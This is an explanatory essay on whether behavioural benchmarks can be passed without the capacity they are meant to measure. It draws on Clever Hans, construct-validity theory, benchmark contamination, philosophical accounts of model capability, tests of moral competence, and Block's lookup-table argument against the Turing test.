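# Whether behavioural benchmarks can be passed without the capacity they are meant to measure

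## Benchmarks and the capacities they are meant to measure

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to infer from a system's behaviour whether it has some capacity, such as sight, arithmetic or an understanding of what other people believe. Developers of artificial intelligence use such benchmarks to rank their models, and psychologists have long given similar tasks to children and animals. The inference goes wrong when a substitute, meaning anything other than the intended capacity, produces the passing behaviour.

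### Clever Hans

The standard example is Hans, a horse that a former mathematics teacher named von Osten tutored for four years and exhibited daily in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping with his right forefoot and by moving his head. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out signals from von Osten. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. That September, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

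The psychologist Carl Stumpf then opened a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. As Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* (1911), he began by comparing trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. He mixed the two so that a tired or sulky horse would do badly on both. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

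| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans was therefore getting something from the people around him, and Pfungst next tested which sense the horse was using. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in view or out of it. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 2 of 35 when he certainly could not. An earlier version of this test, using von Osten's own blinders, had misled people, and a Berlin newspaper reported that the horse still answered correctly with blinders on. Those blinders were too small, and in more than a third of the trials with them nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the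 edge.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. A questioner who had just set a problem leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number the questioner's head jerked up by a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. When he lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not he had asked a question. When he asked for three plus four but kept still until the count reached fourteen, Hans tapped fourteen times. In the laboratory he played the horse himself, tapping with his hand while 25 people who did not know the purpose of the experiment thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same kind of involuntary movement, seldom as large as a millimetre.

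Two features of Hans's case bear on benchmarks generally. First, varying the questions gave no protection. The range of Hans's feats had impressed people, but he answered questions about fractions, calendars and chords alike with taps or a head movement, and cues from the questioner prompted all of these responses. Pfungst remarks that von Osten, who never moved on to harder problems until he thought the easier ones secure, would have been amazed had he skipped ahead and asked for the logarithm of 1000. Second, Hans's admirers had long known the decisive evidence, which was that he did badly when the questioner did not know the answer, but they explained it by saying that the horse lost respect for an ignorant questioner.

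### From a score to a capacity

A very short arithmetic benchmark might consist of twenty written sums, each adding two numbers below a hundred. Each sum is an item. Under the success rule, a system passes an item if its answer exactly matches the stored answer. The grader applies this rule. Here the grader is a few lines of code, but for essays or conversations it may be a person or another model. The overall score is the share of items passed, so a system that passes 18 of the 20 scores 90%.

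The score on those twenty sums is interesting mainly because of what people infer from it, and the inference has two steps. The first goes from these sums to other sums of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the questions in the set) from *generalized accuracy* (performance across the wider stock of similar questions). Statistical methods can estimate the second from the first. If the twenty sums are drawn at random from that stock, 18 right answers give a 95% interval for generalized accuracy of roughly 70% to 97%. With 1,800 right out of 2,000, the interval narrows to little more than one percentage point either side of 90%.

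The other step is from "gets sums like these right" to "can add", and adding more test items does not support it. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer. Ten thousand more questions from the same people would have made that figure very precise without showing whether he could add. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a similar case, a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs but whose items came from a tutorial website that was in the top-scoring models' training data. The scores are reproducible, but they measure memory for particular solutions.

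Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Theorists still disagree about whether a test is valid because the capacity causes the scores or because evidence supports a particular interpretation of them. On either view, it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what it is valid for. Correct answers to twenty two-digit sums, for example, might be decent evidence that a system can add two-digit numbers but very poor evidence that it reasons mathematically.

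In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short written answers to the problems) and a metric (exact match with the stored answer). They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but find its validity much less clear when people read the scores as showing "logical reasoning". Adam Mahdi, a senior author on the paper, told NBC News, as reported in Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*, that a first grader who correctly says two plus five is seven has very likely not shown a mastery of arithmetic reasoning by doing so.

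A score can also understate a model's capacity. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined require answers in a structured data format such as JSON. A model that solves a puzzle but makes a formatting error fails the item, and that failure is little evidence about its ability to solve puzzles.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed the research literature to find out how much attention benchmark makers pay to these issues. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model did a first screening that left 522 papers. Twenty-nine specialists then read these and selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially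 changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed.

Many benchmarks do not clearly define the capacity they are meant to measure, so it is unclear what passing them would show. Of the 445 papers, 21.8% gave no definition. Where papers did give one, the reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues' popular account of their review, counts more loosely and puts the share of papers without a clear definition at about half.

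Bean and colleagues also found that 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some items from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% took all of them from a single one. Human exams and other pre-existing sources supplied items for 38.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives 38.2% as the share reusing earlier benchmarks or exams, so the safest estimate for reuse is around four in ten. An exam written for people reflects its own assumptions. If it forbids calculators, for instance, its writers will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score is then weak evidence of ability with harder numbers.

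Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. I would not rely on the exact percentages.

Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and agreement between reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences. More importantly, it is a study of how people build tests. Failing to define a capacity weakens the case for treating a benchmark score as evidence of it, but does not show that any particular model passed without that capacity.

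### What training puts within a model's reach

Reuse matters more for language models than for schoolchildren because of how developers train the models. A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, it receives passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. In later stages, the model produces whole answers, and people, another model or a checking program score them. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

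Because of the first stage, a model may already have seen the test items. Benchmark items and their answers circulate on the web, in papers and in code repositories, and their presence in training data is called contamination. Bean and colleagues call it "basically inevitable", even if nobody trains on test items deliberately, because training datasets are too big to clean thoroughly. A model also doesn't need to have seen the exact item. Closely related text or cues in the wording of a question may be enough. For example, models have done well on some image benchmarks without receiving the images.

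The later stages of training give a model another way to pass a benchmark without the capacity it is meant to measure. Rewards strengthen whatever earned the score, which may not be what the developers intended. The parallel with Hans is fairly close. Von Osten gave the horse bread and carrots for right answers, intending to teach him arithmetic, but Hans learned to watch for head movements. Pfungst calls the result "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education". A model rewarded for answers that graders prefer may likewise become good at producing those answers, which are not always correct.

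### Three questions about a pass

A model that could have memorised a benchmark may not have done so, and even if it did, its score may still be informative.

Whether a system without the capacity could pass is a question about the benchmark. One can answer it without examining any particular system, by describing or building a substitute for the capacity that would be enough to pass. If the items and answers are on the web, a system without the capacity clearly could pass.

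Even if a benchmark can be passed without the capacity it is meant to measure, a particular system may not have passed it that way. The answers to twenty sums may have been in a model's training data, and the model may still be able to work them out. To show that Hans relied on a cue, Pfungst had to take the cue away and watch the performance collapse, then supply it himself and watch the performance return.

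How much a pass should change our belief depends on how likely the pass would have been with the capacity and how likely without it. When the questioner knew the sum, a horse that could add and a horse that watched heads would both have been right nearly every time, so a right answer gave no reason to favour either account. When nobody knew the sum, the horse that watched heads was right about one time in ten, so a run of right answers would have counted heavily in favour of arithmetic.

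The third question is hard to answer because the second of those likelihoods covers every substitute, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. Several respected naturalists said they were convinced by Hans because they could see no other way for a horse to do what he did. Stumpf withheld judgement, but he admits in his introduction to Pfungst's book that before the blinder tests even he could not believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed.

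## What it takes to have a capacity

A student who copies from a neighbour can pass a history exam without knowing any history, and one who knows the whole syllabus can panic and fail. Teachers explain both cases by distinguishing students' performance, which is what they do on the day, from their capacity, which is what they are able to do. Cognitive scientists make the same distinction and usually call the capacity a competence.

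*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the paper that introduced construct validity to psychologists at large, describes both errors. Cronbach and Meehl write that an intelligence test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises pupils' scores but does not improve their schoolwork. And if students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores are weaker evidence about their mathematics than the examiner supposed.

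The gap between performance and capacity can be wide in language models, because their scores depend heavily on how a question is asked. Adding a few worked examples before a question raises scores on many tasks, and so does asking for intermediate steps. On one set of abstract puzzles, researchers improved a model's results just by changing how the software split the input into pieces. Worked examples might teach a model something new, but splitting the input differently cannot, so the model must already have been able to do better.

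### The vase inspector

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to define exactly what it takes for a model to have an ability. Their running example is whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The crudest test would be to show him one vase in one room and credit him with the ability if he judged it correctly. They set out three requirements to explain what is wrong with this test.

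Having an ability requires being able to succeed reliably. Kevin has an even chance of guessing right about a single vase, but only about one chance in a thousand of guessing right about ten in a row. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of its answer at random. It could answer any question correctly by luck, but it would be silly to say that it can do arithmetic.

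An ability also must not depend on how someone draws it out. Kevin keeps his ability to spot forgeries when somebody dims the lights, although he may start getting them wrong. For a language model, the lighting corresponds to the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities, and the rest of the software around it. Harding and Sharadin count all of these as background conditions, and identify the model with its architecture and trained weights.

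Together, these two requirements give what they take to be the working view among practitioners, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. This view is too generous because it leaves out their remaining requirement, that success must not be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen all the vases before, with their labels, and remember which was which. Or he may be picking out the battered vases in a collection where those happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he is right every time in good light but may have no idea how to recognise a forgery.

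A user could instruct a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then ask for 23 plus 34. The model would correctly output 57, but nobody would take this as a sign that it can add. An evaluator could do the same for every sum in a benchmark by writing the right answer into each prompt. The model would then score 100% by repeating those answers, and under the working view, it would count as able to add.

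### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin adapt an idea that philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century: a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. In their version, a model has a capacity if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

They count an output as an attempt at addition if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at adding. They do not assume that models have intentions. To test this in practice, they propose checking that the output changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. For "What is 23 + 34?", the answer should change to 58 if 23 becomes 24, but stay at 57 if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to output 57 fails the first check. A model instructed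 to give a random number between 50 and 60 might also output 57, but it will probably give a different number when the plus sign becomes the word "plus".

Because an attempt need not succeed, the analysis can handle the anxious student as well as the cheat. The evaluator asks many questions, discards the answers that were not attempts, and measures how often the rest are right, repeating this under several sets of conditions. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 sums and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 57%, but its success rate when it tries is 95%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the success rate becomes weaker evidence as more answers are discarded.

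When von Osten changed the sum he gave Clever Hans, the number of taps changed, and when he merely reworded the question, it presumably did not. By those checks, Hans was trying to add. He fails only if the evaluator also replaces a questioner who knows the answer with one who doesn't. The sum stays the same, so a horse that was adding would go on tapping the same number. An evaluator using the definition would therefore reach the right verdict on Hans only if they had already thought of the questioner as a possible source of the answer. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that, to rule out a rival explanation, an evaluator has to find a change to the input for which the rival explanation predicts a different response than the capacity does.

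The check has a different weakness on tasks with only two possible answers. Suppose Kevin carefully studies a superb forgery of a Ming vase and calls it genuine. The evaluator replaces it with a real Ming vase, and he calls that genuine too. Because his answer did not change when the correct answer did, the check classes his first verdict as not an attempt, and the evaluator discards it. Discarding Kevin's honest mistakes in this way raises his success rate. The fault lies in the check rather than in the definition, since forgery detection is obviously the best explanation of what Kevin was doing. Harding and Sharadin present the check as only one way of applying their definition.

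Harding and Sharadin concede other limits. In translation, almost any change to the wording changes the task, so there is almost nothing irrelevant to vary. A behavioural check also cannot separate two capacities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Understanding a language and being exhaustively sensitive to which words occur together might be such a pair, and philosophers have imagined machines that pass every test in this way. For cases like these, Harding and Sharadin think researchers will have to look at the computation inside the model.

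A model that never tries is a harder case for the definition itself. Suppose developers train a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt can get it to attempt any. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin amend the definition to require that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. For a system that only writes text, an action is available to the extent that the model has some real probability of producing words that count as doing it. The model trained against hate speech has no such action available, so it lacks the ability.

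### When the route matters

People mostly define the capacity to add by its results. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, cites work showing that language models use trigonometry to add. A system that gets the right sum this way for any pair of numbers is adding, even though no school teaches the method. Similarly, if a repaired program does what it should, it makes little difference whether the programmer reasoned from the error message or tried changes until one worked.

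Some capacities, such as seeing, are defined partly by how a person arrives at the answer. Someone who hears from a friend that there is a red ball behind the screen can report the ball correctly without having seen it. Likewise, a model can answer questions about a picture correctly by guessing from their wording, without having seen what the picture shows. Many people think moral judgement also depends on how the answer is reached. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, starts from the premise that evaluators need to know how a model reached a decision as well as what it decided. It contrasts moral questions with problems in mathematics and code, which often have objectively correct answers.

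If a capacity is defined by its results, a substitute for it must fail on some inputs, even if the benchmark doesn't include them. For example, a program "repaired" by storing the expected outputs of its tests will fail on other inputs, and a broad enough set of inputs would expose it. But if the capacity is defined by how the results are produced, a substitute could in principle give correct results on every input.

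It also settles most of the puzzle about rules of thumb that always work. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had a shortcut that gave the right answer on all vases, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries with it. That seems right, since people want forgery detectors for their verdicts. Sorting by wear and tear is a substitute for that capacity because it works only in a collection where the forgeries happen to be battered. But if every forger in history had used a pigment unknown to the Ming potters, looking for that pigment would be an excellent way to detect forgeries.

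To say that a system always adds correctly, we have to specify a range of numbers. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a table with 10,000 entries gives the right answer to every sum that the short arithmetic benchmark could contain. The table has the capacity to answer sums of numbers below 100, but not the capacity for addition, because it has no entry for 100 plus 1. Children also memorise the sums of single digits, but this doesn't count against their ability to add, because they also learn a procedure that extends those sums to numbers of any length.

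Harding and Sharadin also allow for abilities that exist only in a particular setting. If an auctioneer's stock consists entirely of vases that Kevin has memorised, the auctioneer can sensibly employ him to pick out the forgeries. Kevin has the ability in that setting, though not in general. By this reasoning, Hans could also answer sums in a setting where everyone he met knew the answers, which was nearly the case before Pfungst tested him.

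### Three accounts of a valid test

Psychologists have argued for seventy years about what makes a test valid, and their positions lead to quite different conclusions about a system that passes a test in an unexpected way.

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a psychological attribute gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the system of laws that connect it with other attributes and with things people can observe. One of their examples is an imaginary test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on it correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores do not correlate with social class or career plans, which they should if the test measured academic ambition instead. The whole pattern, including the missing correlations, supports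 the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

On this view, using an unusual method doesn't by itself show that someone lacks a capacity. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways, because theory ties both measurements to the same quantity. If Kevin has an eye for forgeries, he should also do well with vases he has never seen and be able to say what is wrong with a fake. He has the capacity if he can do all of this, whatever his method, but not if he has only memorised labels, which won't help him with a new vase. Cronbach and Meehl still recommend watching people work to find out what a test measures. They mention a Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

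Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores rather than of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) turns Kane's version into a procedure for benchmarks. Researchers state the inference they want to make, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. If we discover that Kevin has memorised the saleroom's stock, for example, we can still conclude that he will be right about the vases already there, but not that he will be right about the vase arriving tomorrow.

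In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Kevin's score fails the second condition as a measure of any eye for forgeries, because memory produced it. It would fail even if he had memorised every vase in the world, so this is the strictest of the three accounts about substitutes that work perfectly. The account also implies that a test can be valid for people and invalid for language models. For example, people's scores might differ because some people reason better, while models' scores differ because some models had more of the answers in their training data.

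### The case for a network, and its difficulties

Freiesleben argues that researchers who test language models should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. He thinks Borsboom's account requires too much, because there must be something inside the model that really is reasoning or an understanding of other minds. Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as representing particular places or doing addition. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to conclude that models therefore have no capacities to measure, because talk of capacities helps people describe and predict what models do. Kane's account requires too little, because it explains how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that theoretical attributes usually need a network of the kind Cronbach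 and Meehl describe.

Researchers would begin with a theory and then write the benchmark. Freiesleben's example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write a separate test for each reasoning task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and combine the results into a weighted score. Then they would check, over many models, whether that score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and whether it is unrelated to emotional intelligence, as Freiesleben assumes for the example. Such checks are easier with models than with people, because psychologists can't easily put the same people through dozens of tests.

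Freiesleben quotes an objection from Borsboom and colleagues that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. Even without such a structure, Freiesleben argues, the correlations give some justification for using psychological words about models.

Hans shows that such correlations may be weak evidence of a capacity. The range of his feats would have counted in his favour under a network of human abilities, although a single substitute produced them all. Leaked answers could likewise raise a language model's scores on reasoning and working memory together. Hans was exposed because his score depended on what the questioner knew, a relation that no theory of arithmetic would normally include. Freiesleben's proposal therefore needs networks that include predictions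 that would fail if a likely substitute were producing the scores, as Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example does with academic ambition. A list of abilities that tend to occur together in people does not provide such predictions by itself.

Freiesleben argues that a theory of human abilities is the right place to start with language models, even if researchers later have to revise it, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would of a person. But when a model's results don't fit the human theory, the mismatch alone is not enough to identify the cause. For example, some studies suggest that models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working memory. This might mean that the reasoning tests are bad, that the memory tests are bad, or that reasoning in models does not depend on working memory as it does in people. Freiesleben would usually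 suspect the benchmarks first, which is sensible given how little checking most of them have had, but the data alone do not establish that the benchmarks are at fault.

Few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with such networks, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Tests of language models' morality have been compared with one another. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long superseded, answered consistently within each of several moral questionnaires, but their results on different questionnaires hardly correlated, which suggests that the questionnaires were probably not all measuring the same thing in those two models.

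### Moral competence

Morality is the hardest case for any of these accounts, because people disagree about whether the capacity includes how an answer is reached. In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model convincingly imitates moral reasoning without doing any.

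In recent studies, people have often preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist. Some researchers have gone on to describe the models as moral experts, but the philosopher Joshua May objects that this "assumes more than plausible-sounding advice". Most existing tests cannot settle whether the models have such expertise. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that the tests mainly check whether a model's verdicts match human judgements on curated scenarios. A model that only imitated human moral talk would do well on such a test.

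Haas and colleagues propose varying the details of a scenario, both those that should matter and those that should not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but much less so if the lie protects a surprise party, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. This is in effect Harding and Sharadin's check for trying, applied to ethics. Models can fail this check badly. In one study the paper describes, they gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether the questions were multiple choice or called for a short open reply.

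In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that language models generally did better than people without philosophical training on standard moral vignettes, which highlight the morally important features. When the researchers buried those features among irrelevant details, several of the models did worse than those people. This is good evidence that the models' success on the standard vignettes depended partly on the highlighting. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked moral competence, because a system might be bad at finding moral considerations but still weigh them well once it has found them.

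Passing the variations would not fully solve the facsimile problem. May says that a system which produces predictions without responding to the relevant reasons is not competent. Such a system could still pass if it were very good at predicting people's verdicts, because people change their verdict for the surprise party and ignore the day of the week. Its answers would differ from a competent system's only where the usual human verdict is a bad guide or where nobody has written about anything similar. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models cannot have encountered before. Their example involves artificial insemination and a tangled set of family relations. A model that matched the case to familiar text might condemn it as incest when none had taken place.

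Whether a perfect predictor would lack anything important depends on why one wants competence. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a perfect predictor could apparently have if the verdicts it predicted were sound. But they also criticise tests for assessing verdicts rather than reasoning, so they evidently want more than matching answers. Haas and colleagues give two reasons for caring how a model reaches its answers. The first is that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for instance if hospitals used it to help allocate organs for transplant. On this argument, a substitute that never failed would be good enough, because how the model reaches its answers matters only as a guide to future results. The second is that the public needs to see how and why a model reached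 its answer. A flawless imitation would still fail to meet this need, because the explanation it offered would not be the real one.

May does not think that current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues the opposite, that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to put any moral problem they like to one. This is worth trying, because a reader's own dilemma is less likely to be in the training data than a textbook one. But a good conversation is still moral performance, and Haas and colleagues ask what produces it. Supporters of the models can fairly reply that people seldom ask this of one another, and the charge of a double standard needs a separate answer.

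### Having a capacity and using it

Suppose that Kevin is a real expert who also happens to recognise every vase on the table. He gets them all right from memory, without looking at a glaze. His score is no evidence of his expertise, even though he has it. Similarly, most adults answer seven times eight from memory but could work it out if they had to.

A model that answered from memory may still have the capacity. Harding and Sharadin's procedure allows for this because it discards the remembered answers and measures how well the model does on questions where it has to try. An expert Kevin would get the same marks as an ignorant one on the familiar vases, but much higher marks on new ones.

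A system can also fail at something it has the capacity to do. For example, after training on people's preferences between answers, language models are much less likely to write hate speech or explain how to make weapons. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly changes how often a model tries, not what it can do, since a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. A filter that blocks harmful outputs also leaves the model's ability intact. They compare it to bubble wrap around a vase, which doesn't make the person standing next to it any less able to break vases.

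Whether it matters more that a model has an ability or that it uses that ability depends on what the test is for. Someone checking whether a model could help to make a pathogen needs to know whether it has the ability, even if it never shows it in ordinary use. A hospital that relies on a model to weigh patients' claims needs to know that the model actually does so, because a model that can weigh moral reasons but instead gives the closest familiar verdict would not help the patients.

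## Whether any test of behaviour could be proof

Pfungst exposed Hans by changing who knew the answer, and a new vase would expose Kevin if he had only memorised the old ones. Each substitute for the capacity worked on one test but would fail a better one. Philosophers have long argued about whether passing any test, however good, could prove that the capacity is there. Most of them have focused on the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

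### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought it absurd to settle what "think" means by surveying how people use the word. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing's prediction that computers would play this game well in about fifty years.

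Unlike the twenty sums, Turing's test has no fixed items. The interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer. Turing proposed that passing would be enough to show that a machine thinks, but he did not require it, since a machine might think so differently from us that it would be bad at imitating a person.

### Block's machine

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which appeared in 1981, began by making Turing's proposal harder to attack. Human interrogators might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, or fall for a stupid one, so he took them out. On his improved version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes. (By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being cleverer than somebody else.)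 He then argued that even this capacity is not enough:

1. A machine could store a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some fixed length, such as an hour.
2. It would reply sensibly whatever the interrogator typed, so it would pass.
3. It would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore passing does not suffice for intelligence.

A typist can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers going through them all and writing down how his Aunt Bertha, for example, would reply at each point. The result is a tree, with a branch for each thing the interrogator might type first, a reply attached to it, a further branch for each thing the interrogator might type next, and so on. During the test, the machine follows the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the attached reply. Block says that the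 machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any good pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

The idea is older than Block's paper. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1956 passage in which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy describe a machine with a stored response to every possible input. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense.

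There are three reasons to doubt that the machine would pass. It would know nothing about this morning's news, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway wouldn't either. It would also have to pause in the right places. McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the programmers must store timings as well as words. And the machine would fail any test longer than the programmers had planned for. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. These points complicate the second premise but don't overturn it.

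### The size of the table

The number of entries the table needs makes the first premise harder to accept. Suppose the interrogator uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words and types 100 words in the whole test. Each word could be any of the 10,000, so there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible inputs, and the table needs an entry for each. Inputs of just twenty words would already require roughly 10^80 entries, about the number of atoms in the observable universe.

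Most of those inputs are gibberish, but a person would have some reply to gibberish, so the machine must have one too. Even leaving gibberish out would still leave a huge number of inputs. Shieber uses an estimate that each word of ordinary English carries about five bits of information, equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely words. A hundred words then give about 10^150 possibilities. For an hour of conversation, Block's rough count is 10^1500, and McDermott's is above 10^17,000.

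Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. A definition of life would likewise be wrong if it counted paper clips as alive. This is a good defence of his conclusion, but people who look at a test result are rarely defining intelligence. They want to know about a particular machine, which is made from a limited number of atoms.

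Shieber develops this into a case for the Turing test, in two steps. The first is to infer, from the conversations an interrogator had, how the machine would do in the ones they might have had. Suppose we choose k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of them. If it could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of doing that well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

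In the second step, Shieber estimates the most that any machine could store. He assumes one bit in each of the smallest physically meaningful volumes, fills the whole universe with them, and rounds up to 10^200 bits. A table of that size could cover only about 670 bits of questions, which is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, 800 words of questions would still exceed the table's capacity.

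A machine the size of the universe would also take billions of years to retrieve its replies. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) therefore adds the condition that signals travel no faster than light, which cuts the longest conversation a memorizing machine could handle to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, Shieber calculates 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

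### What compression leaves open

A machine that passes a few minutes of unrestricted questioning must therefore compress, working its replies out from something vastly smaller than a list of them. According to Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, several critics have concluded that to explain how such a small program could do so well, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

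Aaronson calls this reply "extremely interesting" but does not endorse it. It implies that two programs could give identical replies and yet only one have a mind, because it was compact and the other was a gigantic table. Block complains instead that anyone who adds a condition about storage to the definition of intelligence has accepted his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine. Block is right, but Shieber can agree, because he claims that behaviour gives us very strong evidence about what happens inside. Shieber also says that he has answered only Block's objection to the test, and that another might succeed.

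Caution is warranted partly because a substitute for the capacity can be compact. Hans stored no answers and followed a short rule, which was to tap until the questioner's head moved. Block tells a similar story about a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Jones needs no table of positions and can cope with any game, but his play is no evidence that he is good at chess.

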